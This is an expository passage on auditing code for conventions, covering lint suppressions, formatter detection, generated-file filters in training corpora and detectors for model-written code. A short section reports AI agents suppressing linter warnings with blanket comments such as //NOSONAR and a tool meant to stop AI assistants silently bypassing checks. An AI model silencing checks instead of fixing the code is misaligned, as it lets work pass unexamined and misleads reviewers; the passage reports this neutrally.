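Counts of disabled rules can be misleading. Of 1,523 projects, 49.1 percent turned off W503, the most frequently disabled rule in Flake8. W503 warns about line breaks before an operator, but PEP 8 now suggests putting them there. When dusty-phillips opened the issue *Document that W503 generated by pycodestyle is not PEP 8-compliant* (2018) on Black's GitHub page, one of Black's developers confirmed the incompatibility. Many projects presumably disabled the warning to satisfy PEP 8 or Black.

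Some of the 49.1 percent may have listed W503 only to preserve a default. The checks come from a program called pycodestyle, whose source code puts W503 on the list of rules to ignore by default. The list also contains the opposite rule, W504, which has been ignored by default since its introduction in April 2018, according to pycodestyle's *Developer's notes*. If a Flake8 project writes its own `ignore` list, that list replaces the default one, so a team that wants to ignore one more rule has to repeat W503 to keep it off.

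Pylint, another Python linter, creates a similar problem because it can generate a configuration file with its options already filled in. If a project keeps that file, dozens of settings look like deliberate choices although the tool wrote them. Comparing the file with a new one generated by the same version of Pylint shows which lines somebody changed.

Many projects also have no linter configuration. Loriot, Madeiral and Monperrus (2019), in *Styler*, searched 148,127 Java projects for configuration files for Checkstyle, a Java linter, and found them in 3,793, or 2.56 percent. They searched only for common file names, so the true share is higher. The three most widely used rules all concerned formatting.

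### Suppression comments

In the last section, a `parceltrack` reviewer let an author omit a timeout on a call to a test server. If the project enabled Ruff's rule for missing timeouts, the author could record the exception in the code:

```python
requests.get("http://localhost:8000/health")  # noqa: S113  # local test server
```

This comment supports the rule, because its author acknowledged the rule and explained why one case is different. Configuration files can hold the same kind of evidence. Salesforce's *Suppress Violations* gives an example that allows up to five violations in one old file, with the reason "Legacy code - refactor planned".

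Hundreds of suppressions without reasons suggest that people don't accept the rule. The count means little without the number of places where the rule applies:

suppression rate = suppressed violations / places where the rule applies

If a codebase has 1,000 network calls and suppresses timeout warnings on 20 of them, the suppression rate is 2 percent, which is consistent with developers following the rule. With only 25 calls, the same 20 suppressions would be a rate of 80 percent, and developers are probably ignoring the rule.

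*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of such comments. It covers 7,357 Pylint suppressions in 46 Python projects, and 35.5 percent of them concern conventions such as naming and style. One project, `salt`, had 3,200 of the suppressions, while 14 projects had none, so a pooled count may mostly describe `salt`.

Hu and colleagues then examined ten of the projects and found that 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8 percent) hid no warning. Some had outlived the problem, and others used a rule name that Pylint had since changed. In `yapf`, a Python formatter, 136 of 138 suppressions were useless, so counting them would suggest resistance to Pylint's rules that hardly existed. Counting comments can also understate how much is suppressed. One comment at the top of a file first hid three warnings and later hid 56 more,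 hundreds of lines away, which the later authors may never have seen. It is better to run the linter with suppressions disabled and count the violations.

The researchers also searched the code history and asked developers for the reasons behind suppressions. Of 206 suppressed warnings in Python, they attributed 73 to a custom convention and 63 to a mistake by the linter. One developer kept a function called `getvalue()`, despite a naming warning, to match the name in an external library. That suppression is evidence that the code follows a local convention instead of the linter's general rule. However, these explanations came from only 33 commits, and a single commit can contain many warnings.

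*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) studied 1,425 Java projects and found that developers had suppressed most kinds of warning at least once, but only a few kinds frequently. An occasional suppression is therefore normal, but a rule suppressed far more often than others is worth examining more closely.

Many suppressed violations of a rule may mean that a team has just started to take it seriously. *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes an ESLint feature for teams that want to enforce a rule without first fixing all their old code. ESLint records the existing violations in `eslint-suppressions.json` and then enforces the rule as an error on new code. If a file had two recorded violations and now has five, ESLint reports all five. The suppression file's history will show whether the counts are falling.

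AI tools add suppressions too. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is justified and either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. For Java, the agent's instructions favour the comment `//NOSONAR`, which silences every warning on a line without naming a rule. Such a comment records a model's judgement, and the person who merged the change may not have considered the rule. Auditors should count these suppressions separately where the version history identifies the author.

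A written reason may also be a response to a tool. thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter* reports suppression comments that lack a recorded justification, partly to keep AI assistants from silently bypassing checks. People and agents in a project that uses it have to supply a reason, so the reason's content is better evidence of a deliberate choice than its presence.

### Three kinds of rule, and ESLint's retreat from formatting

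Rules also differ in how likely they are to reveal a convention. typescript-eslint divides most lint rules into three kinds:

- Logical rules concern what the code does when it runs. One example is a missing `await`, the keyword that makes code wait for a slow operation to finish.
- Stylistic rules mostly concern names and the choice between roughly equivalent constructions, such as two ways of writing a function.
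- Formatting rules are a subset of stylistic rules that concern only details like spaces and semicolons, which don't affect how the code runs.

A logical rule, such as not reading a large file twice, often makes sense in any project, so it needn't reflect a shared custom. Stylistic rules are the most promising place to look for conventions. Formatting rules can express conventions too, but a formatter may produce the same patterns as a by-product.

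ESLint once checked all three kinds. According to ESLint's announcement (2023), when it appeared in 2013, JavaScript programmers were arguing over whether linters should check formatting. JSHint, an older linter, was dropping its formatting checks, and a separate tool called JSCS checked formatting instead. Users wanted one tool instead of two, so ESLint's developers matched JSCS's features and eventually absorbed it.

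As style guides such as Airbnb's became popular, users asked ESLint's developers for more options and exceptions. With nearly 300 rules, the developers could no longer prevent conflicts between them. Each rule worked in isolation, so one that inserted a new line could not determine how far to indent it. The developers froze the stylistic rules in 2020. In November 2023, they deprecated the formatting rules in version 8.53.0 and recommended formatters such as Prettier instead.

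The rules continue in a separate project, ESLint Stylistic, maintained by Anthony Fu. ESLint's developers promised to keep the original rules in ESLint until at least version 10. That version is now out, and support for version 9 ended in August 2026, so an auditor who finds an old rule such as `semi` should check which version of ESLint the project runs. If fewer projects configure `semi` after 2023, many programmers may have switched to the ESLint Stylistic rule or let a formatter handle semicolons, so the decline wouldn't show that they stopped caring about them.

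That change of tools affects the evidence. If a developer leaves out a semicolon, ESLint reports the line and the name of the rule, and can fail the build. The developer then has to fix the line, suppress the report or change the configuration. A formatter rewrites the layout of the whole file and adds the semicolon itself. Both tools can lead to identical code, but only ESLint reports the omission as a violation of a named rule. The difference is smaller when ESLint fixes violations automatically, or when the build rejects files that a formatter would change.

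### What linters cannot check

Some written rules, such as those requiring meaningful names, are never added to a linter configuration because nobody can reduce them to a simple test. pycodestyle's documentation says the tool doesn't enforce all of PEP 8, partly for this reason and partly because some rules are only guidelines. A rule's absence from the configuration is therefore weak evidence that a project's maintainers don't care about it.

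Language models can check some of these rules. *Checkstyle+* (Dodor and Lopes, 2025) adds a language model to Checkstyle to check nine naming and documentation rules from Google's Java style guide. The guide requires a capital letter at the start of each word after the first in a method name. Checkstyle accepts `checkperfectsquare` because it can't detect where one word ends and the next begins, but a language model can.

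Dodor and Lopes tested Checkstyle and Checkstyle+ on 380 Java files from programming competitions, which contained 1,436 violations according to a human check. Checkstyle found 1,052 of them (73 percent). Checkstyle+ found 1,434 (99.9 percent) with one false alarm, but it took 47 seconds per file instead of 0.9 and cost about four cents per file.

The result is less impressive as a test of meaningful names. Most of the naming rules concerned capital letters and underscores, and the tool reported broader readability concerns as optional warnings, which did not count as violations. In an earlier trial on ten files, the same model at the same randomness setting had found only 88 percent of the violations. Competition programs are also unrepresentative of projects where many people have to agree on names.

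Over ten runs on the same files, the model's reports were 92 percent similar in wording when they covered only explicit violations, but 55 percent when they included the warnings. An auditor could use a model like this to find names that seem unclear, but would still need to read the review threads to learn whether anyone in the project objects to them.

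## Detecting formatter output

Reviewers at `parceltrack` never mention quotes or line breaks, because Black standardizes both before anyone opens a pull request. An auditor tracing the source of those patterns has to look for signs of the formatter in the project's files and history, then compare the code's layout with the formatter's output.

### How a formatter works

A formatter first parses the file into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. A function call, for example, is one node with its arguments branching off it. The tree omits most spaces and line breaks, so different layouts of the same call usually produce the same tree. The formatter then writes the code out again by its own rules. Prettier, a formatter for JavaScript and several other languages, takes the maximum line length into account at this stage and wraps code where necessary.

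Black puts a whole statement on one line if it fits. Otherwise, it moves the contents of the outermost brackets to their own indented line. If that line is still too long, it puts each argument on a separate line.

Suppose a `parceltrack` developer adds a `headers` argument to the call in `fetch_shipment`, and types it all on one line with single quotes:

```python
def fetch_shipment(tracking_id, headers):
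    response = requests.get('https://api.example.com/v1/status', params={'id': tracking_id}, headers=headers, timeout=10)
```

The call takes up 121 characters, and Black's limit is 88. Moving the arguments to their own line, indented by eight spaces, still leaves 100 characters. So Black gives each argument a line:

```python
def fetch_shipment(tracking_id, headers):
    response = requests.get(
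        "https://api.example.com/v1/status",
        params={"id": tracking_id},
        headers=headers,
        timeout=10,
    )
```

Black changes single quotes to double quotes unless this would require more backslashes, so the single-quoted strings that remain in its output usually contain double quotes, as in `'say "hi"'`.

Black has also added a comma after `timeout=10`. According to Black's style document, this comma lets a later edit add or remove an argument by changing only one line. Without `headers`, the second attempt would have been 83 characters long, which is why the original version of the function has its arguments on one line and no trailing comma.

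If the developer later deletes `headers` but leaves the comma after `timeout=10`, Black keeps one argument per line, even though the arguments would now fit on a single line. Two calls with identical arguments can therefore have different layouts, and Black leaves both unchanged, just because one of the calls used to be longer.

### What gofmt and Prettier leave to a project

Go comes with a formatter, gofmt, that has no style settings. Effective Go's *Formatting* advises programmers who dislike its output to "rearrange your program (or file a bug about gofmt), don't work around it". In *go fmt your code*, Gerrand (2013) promises that users will "never have a debate about spacing or brace position ever again". But Russ Cox, a longtime leader of the Go project, considers it more important that when an algorithm determines the layout, other programs can edit the code without causing spurious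 layout changes (quoted in Willison, 2024). Many other layouts would have served that purpose equally well.

Prettier has options for quotes, semicolons, line width and several other details, mostly for historical reasons. According to Prettier's *Option Philosophy*, people adopt the tool mainly "to stop all the ongoing debates over styles", and each new option just moves the debate to the options. The developers regret some of the existing options and no longer accept requests for more. They also refuse requests to preserve parts of the programmer's layout, because they consider doing so "an option in disguise".

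Even so, all three formatters preserve some of what the author typed:

| Formatter | What a project can set | What survives of the author's layout |
|---|---|---|
| gofmt | Nothing about style | Most line breaks, since gofmt has no width limit |
| Black | Line length, and whether to change quotes | Single blank lines in functions, the effect of trailing commas, and blocks between `# fmt: off` and `# fmt: on` |
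| Prettier | Quotes, semicolons, line width and a few more | Single blank lines, some multi-line objects, and the position of most decorators (labels attached to code) |

According to Prettier's *Rationale*, Prettier keeps a JavaScript object on several lines if the programmer started a new line after the opening brace, even if the object would fit on one line. The developers call this a workaround, which they adopted because they could not find a good general rule.

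An auditor studying people's layout preferences should concentrate on these surviving details, because the formatter accepts more than one form and so doesn't determine which one the code has. The same goes for anything outside the formatter's scope. For example, Prettier doesn't sort imports or add optional braces, and none of the three renames a function during ordinary formatting, so the snake_case names in `parceltrack` must have another source. But gofmt also has a separate mode for rewriting code. Gerrand describes a contributor using two commands to replace an inefficient way of comparing bytes in Go's own code, so uniform wording can also come from a single deliberate command.

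Projects sometimes keep a convention that a formatter doesn't support. WordPress developers put spaces inside parentheses, as in `isArray( value )`, and Prettier has no option for this. According to WordPress' *Proposed JavaScript Coding Standards Revisions for Prettier Compatibility* (2019), they made a modified copy of Prettier that adds one, and by December 2019 they had maintained it for two and a half years. This effort suggests that they cared about the spacing.

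### Looking for traces of a formatter

The easiest evidence to find is a configuration file. Black reads its settings from `pyproject.toml`, a general settings file for Python projects, but its developers discourage configuration, so many projects that use Black have no settings there. Projects may also display the "Code style: black" badge offered in Black's README. Flake8 settings can provide another clue. Black's developers recommend that Flake8 users set `max-line-length = 88` and ignore E203, a warning about spaces before colons that conflicts with Black's style. A project with both settings probably uses Black or a compatible formatter.

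The next place to look is the programs that run automatically when someone saves or submits a change. A pre-commit hook runs just before Git, the version control system, records a commit. Gerrand mentions one that blocks incorrectly formatted Go code. Build checks do a similar job on a server. *black formatter setup* (jdhao, 2024) gives an example whose main command is `black --check --diff .`, which lists the files Black would change and shows the changes without making them. But a formatter can also run inside a programmer's editor each time a file is saved, which may leave no trace in the repository.

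A repository's history can also help identify formatter output. When a project adopts a formatter, one commit often changes nearly every file. `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line, then attributes most of the code to whoever ran the formatter. Black's migration guide therefore recommends reformatting everything in one commit if possible and listing that commit in a file called `.git-blame-ignore-revs`, so that Git can skip it. An auditor can find the reformatting commit in that file. If the project has no such file, the auditor can search for a commit that changed the layout of many files but left their syntax trees almost the same.

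The code just before that commit shows what the programmers did without the formatter. If 55 percent of the strings in `parceltrack` had double quotes before the commit and nearly all had them afterwards, Black made the quotes uniform. If 97 percent already had them, Black only maintained a habit or rule the developers already had.

Reformatting can also erase a real convention. Black's documentation mentions a popular one, using single quotes for data and double quotes for text that people will read. A project can keep this distinction with the `--skip-string-normalization` option. Otherwise, Black removes it from the files, leaving it only in the version history, which many training corpora omit.

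### Counting unchanged files

The most direct test is to run the suspected formatter on a copy of the project, using the project's settings, and count the files it leaves unchanged. Generated files, files copied from other projects and duplicates need separate counts, since they don't show what this project's developers do.

A formatter's output also depends on its version. Black's policy is that code formatted with one release stays unchanged under any other release from the same calendar year, if the options are the same. The first release of each year may change the style. For example, according to Black's *Change Log*, version 26.1.0 began removing the parentheses around multiple exception types in some `except` lines. If the project doesn't record its Black version, trying one stable release from each likely year should be enough. Since version 26.10.0, released in October 2026, Black's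 ready-made check for GitHub has also reported how many files it would change and how many it would leave unchanged.

Suppose Black leaves 39 of the 40 Python files in `parceltrack` unchanged and reformats only `shipment_pb2.py`, which is generated. Then every file that people edit already matches Black's formatting.

Golang Weekly's *Fmty Dmpty* describes a much larger version of the same test, run in March 2017 on popular Go projects with 62,783 Go files. After duplicates were removed, 47,999 files remained, and gofmt left 47,427 of them (98.81 percent) unchanged. Nearly a third of the 572 files that failed were copies of other projects' code. Some of the 572 may have passed when they were first formatted, because gofmt didn't start sorting imports until shortly before Go's first stable version.

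A high count links a project's layout to a formatter, but it doesn't show which patterns the formatter produced. To test a pattern, an auditor can change it in a copy of the project and rerun the formatter. After an auditor switches the strings in `parceltrack` to single quotes, Black restores the double quotes, so it could have produced them. Black doesn't restore a deleted `timeout=10`, so it can't have produced the timeouts.

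### How likely is a match by chance?

Suppose a file contains 100 places where a programmer could reasonably have chosen a different layout. If hand-written code matches the formatter at each place with probability 0.9, and the choices are independent, the probability that the whole file matches is:

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 38,000. Among 47,999 hand-written files of this kind, only one or two would pass by chance.

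The chance that a hand-formatted file matches the formatter's output depends heavily on how many formatting choices the file contains and how often the programmer makes the same choice as the formatter. If the programmer matches the formatter 90 percent of the time, a file with only 10 choices would match with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35, so a match in a short file is weak evidence that a formatter was used. Careful programmers who match it 99 percent of the time would produce a matching file of 100 choices with probability 0.99^100, or 0.37.

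The assumption of independence is the least realistic. A programmer who always types double quotes matches Black at almost every string, in this file and the next. If 10 habits determine the 100 choices, and each habit matches Black with probability 0.9, the probability of a complete match is again 0.35, about 13,000 times the first estimate. Fifty matching files by the same person may add little to the evidence from one.

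How much an auditor should conclude from a match also depends on how common the formatter is in similar projects. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of a formatter after the test = odds before × P(match | formatter) / P(match | no formatter)

Suppose 30 percent of similar projects use Black, and 99 percent of the files in those projects match. The odds that a project uses Black are then 3 to 7 before the test. If the choices are independent, a single matching file raises the odds to more than 10,000 to 1. With 10 habits instead, it raises them to only about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 55 percent.

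Adoption figures can help estimate how likely a file is to have been formatted before it is examined, but few are available. For Go, Gerrand reported in January 2013 that about 70 percent of packages followed gofmt's rules, and in the 2017 test 98.81 percent of files did. Comparing the two figures doesn't give an exact measure of growth, because the first counts packages in general use and the second counts files in popular projects. Still, gofmt's layout was so common by 2017 that its absence from a Go file was more informative than its presence.

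For Python, the 2026 study of popular projects doesn't report what share used Black. It found that 31 percent configured at least one of five tools, but that figure includes some projects that configured only other tools and omits projects that used Black but configured none of the five. Black's README lists well-known users, including Django, pandas, Dropbox and Mozilla, but doesn't show what share of projects use it.

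The starting odds and the probability of a chance match are both uncertain, so measuring a baseline is better than assuming one. Black first appeared in 2018, so an auditor can run it on older Python files and count how many it leaves unchanged. Unusual formatting choices are also stronger evidence of a formatter than common ones. For example, Black puts spaces around the colon in a slice when an expression is more complicated than a variable name, as in `ham[lower : upper + 1]`. Far fewer people do that by hand than type double quotes.

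### When a match or a mismatch misleads

Even a convincing match may not identify the tool, because some formatters are modeled on others. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Ruff's formatter produces nearly the same output as Black. In JavaScript, Biome's *Formatter Option Philosophy* adopts Prettier's approach to options. The difference between Ruff and Black matters little to an auditor who only wants to know whether a tool produced the layout, but it matters more when choosing a version for the test.

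A project may have used a formatter even if most of its files fail the test. WordPress formats its JavaScript with a modified version of Prettier that adds spaces, and standard Prettier would change much of that code by removing them. Black can format selected lines of a file, so a team may have formatted only its recent changes. In that case, the auditor should run the test on recently changed lines instead of whole files.

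Code can also match Black's output without being formatted, since a coding model trained on that output may write the same layout in a project that has never used Black. The layout alone may not distinguish the model's code from formatted code, but version history helps if it shows which code the model wrote.

### Learning a layout from examples

Much simpler systems than today's coding models can reproduce a project's layout from examples. *Towards a Universal Code Formatter through Machine Learning* (Parr and Vinju, 2016) describes one called CodeBuff. Users give it a grammar for the language, the indent size and some sample files, but no layout rules. For each token in the samples, CodeBuff records the whitespace before it and the kind of phrase it belongs to. To format a new file, it removes all the whitespace and finds up to 11 similar recorded cases for each token. It then chooses the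 whitespace to insert by a vote among these cases, weighted toward the closest ones.

Parr and Vinju tested CodeBuff by hiding one file at a time, training on the others and asking it to restore the hidden file's layout. They measured the share of its decisions that differed from the original:

error rate = wrong layout decisions / all layout decisions

The median error rate was 4 percent for Quorum, a programming language that neither researcher had looked at while designing the system. Results were similar for Guava, a Java library from Google, and the researchers attributed this to a program that enforces Guava's style. For an inconsistent collection of database queries, the median was 17 or 19 percent, depending on the grammar. Using more than about ten sample files made little difference.

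CodeBuff shows that a system can reproduce the effects of a rule without having the rule. It doesn't take line length into account, but copies line breaks from similar phrases. This worked very well for Java and database queries, even though many of the original breaks were presumably there to keep lines short.

In a Java example from the CodeBuff paper, two explanations fit the same whitespace. The example is a loop that begins with `for (`, where the opening parenthesis is four characters from the start of the line. If the next line begins with four spaces, it could be indented by the usual amount or aligned with the parenthesis, and the file doesn't show which the programmer intended. CodeBuff records it as an indent because its designers found that this preference gave better results.

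STYLE-ANALYZER (Markovtsev, Long and colleagues, 2019) learns readable formatting rules from a single repository. It predicts spaces, line breaks, indents and quotes using decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the surrounding code. One rule starts a new line and adds a tab after the opening brace of an `if` statement. This rule applied 3,230 times during training and was right in 97.5 percent of cases.

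The researchers tested the system on 19 popular JavaScript repositories, training it on 80 percent of each repository's code and testing it on the rest. On average, weighted by the number of examples, it made a prediction at 95 percent of the places tested, and 94 percent of its predictions matched the real layout. These figures leave out layouts that occurred fewer than 80 times. In the smallest repository, which had 467 lines, the system made predictions at only 57 percent of places, and 81 percent of those predictions were right.

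Neither system had information about why the code looked as it did or what anyone would object to. CodeBuff learned in the same way from samples that Parr and Vinju had formatted by hand and from Guava, whose style was enforced by a program. A predictable layout is therefore poor evidence that anyone intended its details, although it doesn't show that nobody did.

The rules that STYLE-ANALYZER extracts are not necessarily the ones a project's developers follow. Markovtsev and colleagues found that retraining it with a different random seed changed about 75 percent of the rules, even though the developers' expectations had stayed the same.

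## Detecting generated code

Black would reformat only one Python file in `parceltrack`, `shipment_pb2.py`, which is generated. One such file hardly matters, but large corpora contain many. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, describes a corpus of 4,687 company repositories in which generated files account for 189 million of 670 million lines of code, or 28 percent.

### What generators leave behind

Five kinds of generated file are common in code corpora:

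- Message modules are files like `shipment_pb2.py`.
- Parser tables come from tools that read a grammar and write a program to analyse text in that language. They often consist mostly of numbers.
- API clients let a program call another service. Apache Thrift, for example, writes them from a description of the service, so every method follows the same template.
- Project scaffolds are starter files that a framework writes when someone begins a project. The framework's designers expect people to edit them.
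- Minified files are JavaScript or CSS that a tool has compressed for faster downloads, usually by removing line breaks and shortening names.

If a `parceltrack` message has two text fields, `tracking_id` and `status`, the Protocol Buffers compiler produces a file like this one, shortened here:

```python
# -*- coding: utf-8 -*-
# Generated by the protocol buffer compiler.  DO NOT EDIT!
# source: shipment.proto
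from google.protobuf import descriptor as _descriptor
from google.protobuf import descriptor_pool as _descriptor_pool
from google.protobuf.internal import builder as _builder

DESCRIPTOR = _descriptor_pool.Default().AddSerializedFile(b'\n\x0eshipment.proto\"/\n\x08Shipment\x12\x13\n\x0btracking_id\x18\x01 \x01(\t\x12\x0e\n\x06status\x18\x02 \x01(\tb\x06proto3')

_globals = globals()
_builder.BuildMessageAndEnumDescriptors(DESCRIPTOR, _globals)
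_builder.BuildTopDescriptorsAndMessages(DESCRIPTOR, 'shipment_pb2', _globals)
if not _descriptor._USE_C_DESCRIPTORS:
  _globals['_SHIPMENT']._serialized_start=18
  _globals['_SHIPMENT']._serialized_end=65
```

The notice on the second line names the generator and contains an instruction not to edit the file. Below it, a line of nearly 190 characters holds the whole message definition as one encoded literal. Variations on the word "descriptor" recur throughout. Imported modules have underscores in front of their names, which is unusual for Python, and functions have names like `BuildTopDescriptorsAndMessages`, where PEP 8 recommends snake_case. The indent is two spaces instead of four. The compiler's designers may have had good reasons for these choices, but nobody at `parceltrack` was involved in them.

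### Ways to recognise a generated file

The most reliable evidence that a file is generated is a statement by someone who knows where it came from. Developers can provide one by marking the file `linguist-generated` in `.gitattributes`, a Git settings file. Linguist is the library GitHub uses to identify programming languages, and GitHub hides files that it considers generated when showing changes. The `webdev` repository for Google's Dart programming language marks three files this way, including a script called `tool/ci.sh`, which a filename rule would miss because its name doesn't suggest a generator. But many projects never mark their generated files, and a corpus that stores files without their repositories loses the marks.

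Header notices are almost as reliable, and they stay with the file when someone copies it whole. RubyDoc.info's *Linguist::Generated* reproduces the code that checks for them. It checks for the Protocol Buffers notice in the first three lines, Go's "Code generated" notice in the first 40, and the notice from Racc, a parser generator for Ruby, only on the third line.

Filename patterns such as `_pb2.py` and `.min.js` come next. They still work if someone deletes the notice, but not if someone renames the file.

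Rules about a file's contents are less certain. Linguist treats JavaScript and CSS files as minified if their lines average more than 110 characters. It also has a rule for CoffeeScript, a language that compiles to JavaScript, because older versions of the compiler didn't add a notice to their output. If a file has the compiler's usual opening and closing lines, the rule adds one point for each variable name like `_ref` or `_len` and three for each like `__extends`. A file with at least three points is treated as generated, though a comment in the code describes this threshold as "fairly arbitrary".

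Linguist's purpose also limits its usefulness to an auditor. It classes everything in `node_modules`, a folder of downloaded JavaScript libraries, as generated, because nobody needs to review that code in a pull request. But people wrote much of it, following their own projects' conventions. An auditor of one project should exclude the folder without treating its patterns as tool by-products.

Statistical classifiers, which estimate a file's origin from features such as its length and number of imports, are the least reliable method. Researchers mostly use them to look for code generated by language models.

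Regenerating a file is often a decisive test of whether an older generator produced it. An auditor who has `shipment.proto` and the right version of the compiler can run the compiler on it and compare the output with the existing file.

### The filters behind training corpora

StarCoder2's filter has two parts. Lozhkov and colleagues removed every file that the `is_generated` function of go-enry, a library based on Linguist, classified as generated. They also removed files with any of these phrases in the first five lines:

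- "auto-generated"
- "autogenerated"
- "automatically generated"
- "generated automatically"
- "this file is generated"

The notice in `shipment_pb2.py` contains none of the five phrases, so only `is_generated` would detect it. Separate filters removed most minified files and large data tables. For example, in most languages they removed any file whose lines averaged more than 100 characters or that had a line longer than 1,000 characters.

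Earlier model builders used simpler rules or none. In *CERT*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe removing "automatically generated or meaningless files" from the data for PyCodeGPT, a small Python model. They excluded files with names such as `_pb2.py`, `__init__.py` or `setup.py` because these could mislead the model. But people often write `setup.py` by hand, so the rule also discards evidence of how they package their projects.

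PolyCoder, a model trained on 12 programming languages, had no filter for auto-generated files. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, tried to follow the data processing for OpenAI's Codex, whose developers had reported removing such files, but skipped this step because the definition of "auto-generated" was unclear. They did remove very large and very short files, which made up 8 percent of the files and 33 percent of the data. This probably removed some large generated files.

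Savenkov's corpus, from 2026, keeps generated files but counts their lines separately. A file counts as generated if it meets any of four conditions:

- It is in a folder with a name like `generated`, `migrations` or `out`.
- Its name matches a pattern such as `*_pb2.py` or `*.min.js`.
- It is one of four lock files, which record the exact versions of a project's dependencies.
- Its first five lines contain "code generated by" or "do not edit".

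Lock files can be thousands of lines long and contain no program code, so the share of generated code that could mislead anyone about style is below 28 percent.

The table shows how these rules apply to six Python files. Two involve Django, a web framework that generates both scaffolds and "migrations", which are files that update a database. The StarCoder2 column is based on the assumption that go-enry follows Linguist's current rules.

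| File | StarCoder2 | PyCodeGPT | CIDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shipment_pb2.py` as the compiler wrote it | Generated | Generated | Generated |
| The same file with a ten-line licence added at the top | Missed | Generated | Generated |
| The same code in `messages.py`, without the notice | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| `migrations/0001_initial.py`, written by Django | Missed | Missed | Generated |
| `settings.py`, a Django scaffold | Missed | Missed | Missed |
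| `setup.py`, written by hand | Not generated | Removed | Not generated |

StarCoder2's filter misses the notice because the licence pushes it below the third line. The scaffold's notice, "Generated by 'django-admin startproject'", contains none of the five phrases, and Linguist has no rule for it.

After a team has edited a Django project's `settings.py` for three years, the file mixes deliberate choices with lines that nobody has looked at since the first day. A filter that accepts or rejects whole files can't separate the two, but an auditor can do so by creating a new project with the same version of Django and comparing its `settings.py` with the team's.

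Pasted fragments of generated code are harder to find. If a developer copies forty lines from a generated API client into an ordinary file, the file's name and header don't indicate that those lines were generated. A search for duplicates may help, since other projects probably contain the same lines.

StarCoder2's filter can also remove code that people wrote. For example, it would remove a script that begins with the comment "Checks the automatically generated reports", because the comment contains one of the five phrases the filter looks for.

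### Language models as code generators

Language models also generate code but usually add no notice, though some developers add their own in a comment. According to *Where Is Self-admitted Code Generated by Large Language Models on GitHub?* (2024), an average of 43 percent of these comments named the model or its version. Only 4 percent gave the prompt, and 4 percent mentioned whether a person had changed the code.

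*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) uses comments in which developers label code as model-written to locate 9,843 files and 42,792 smaller pieces of code that a model probably wrote. The researchers had to decide how much code each comment covered. For example, if a comment was next to a small function inside a larger one, they assigned it to the small one. Developers who label their model-written code may not be typical, so this collection can't show how much of GitHub's code came from models.

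Coding agents leave other traces. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports about 37,500 matches on GitHub in October 2025 for `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for agents. The file suggests that someone prepared the repository for an agent, but it doesn't show which lines the agent wrote. The paper also says that specific traces like this one are likely to change as the tools do.

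Without such traces, an auditor has to rely on the code alone. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns that Separate Human*, trained a classifier on 117 code samples from Stack Overflow and 411 from nine language models. It distinguished human from model code with 93 percent accuracy, while always guessing "model" would have been right 78 percent of the time. A second classifier identified the correct model out of seven 48 percent of the time.

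The strongest clues in the first test were the sample's size, whether it contained functions and how many imports it had. Rashidi had asked the models for complete solutions, while people on Stack Overflow often post only the lines that answer a question. The classifier may therefore have learned to tell complete programs from excerpts, which would help little with repository files.

*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found that the share of code detectors flagged as probably model-written fell over the years in most of the repositories it covers. This is another reason to doubt the detectors, since working ones would probably have flagged a larger share as more programmers used models.

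Even a good detector produces many false alarms when model-written code is rare. Suppose a model wrote 500 of 10,000 files and people wrote the rest, and a detector catches 95 percent of the model-written files but also flags 10 percent of the human-written ones. It flags 475 model-written files and 950 human-written ones, so people wrote two-thirds of the flagged files.

Savenkov used human reviewers, who rejected repositories that appeared to come from a model with little human involvement. One of the signs they looked for was "stylistically uniform" code. This sign can mislead, because a formatter also makes human-written code uniform.

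### How model code differs from human code

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from more than 34,000 GitHub repositories with versions of each by three models. The models worked from a description of the original function, and the prompts that Improta and colleagues wrote also gave its signature, the line with its name and parameters. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code in all three languages. The third model was gpt-3.5-turbo for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

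| Language | Functions | Average lines, human | Average lines, models | Models' vocabulary as a share of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 285,249 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 88% |
| Java | 221,795 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 88% |
| C | 280,518 | 26.4 | 11.4 | 85% |

The vocabulary is the number of different tokens in all of an author's code. Improta and colleagues take the models' smaller vocabulary as a sign that models reuse the same tokens more. This is weak evidence of repetition, because the models also wrote about half as much code, and a shorter text normally has a smaller vocabulary.

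Their test of predictability is better evidence. They trained simple counting models on part of each author's code and measured the cross-entropy of the rest. In Python, human code scored 5.06 bits per token, DeepSeek-Coder's 4.31 and gpt-3.5-turbo's 5.26, so gpt-3.5-turbo's code was less predictable than human code. They then replaced all names and literal values with placeholders, leaving only the structure. The human score fell to about 0.95 and the models' scores to between 0.75 and 0.82, which shows that varied names had hidden how repetitive some of the model code was. The models' code also had a more predictable structure than human code in Java and C.

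The many unused function arguments in generated code are clearly a by-product rather than a deliberate convention. Pylint found about 27,000 in the human Python code and 213,264 in Qwen2.5-Coder's. The researchers suggest that models copy parameters from the prompt and then write a body that doesn't need them.

These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to code agents write today. The models tested are well behind current ones and wrote single functions without seeing the surrounding project. The study also provides little evidence of how models choose function and parameter names, because the prompts often supplied them.

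### Has human style shifted towards the models'?

In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of language models' influence in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7 percent in early 2023 to 49.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In a separate experiment, they had models solve programming-contest problems or revise human solutions, and the models tended to use snake_case more than people had. Names in the repositories also grew longer over time, and the models tended to use longer names too.

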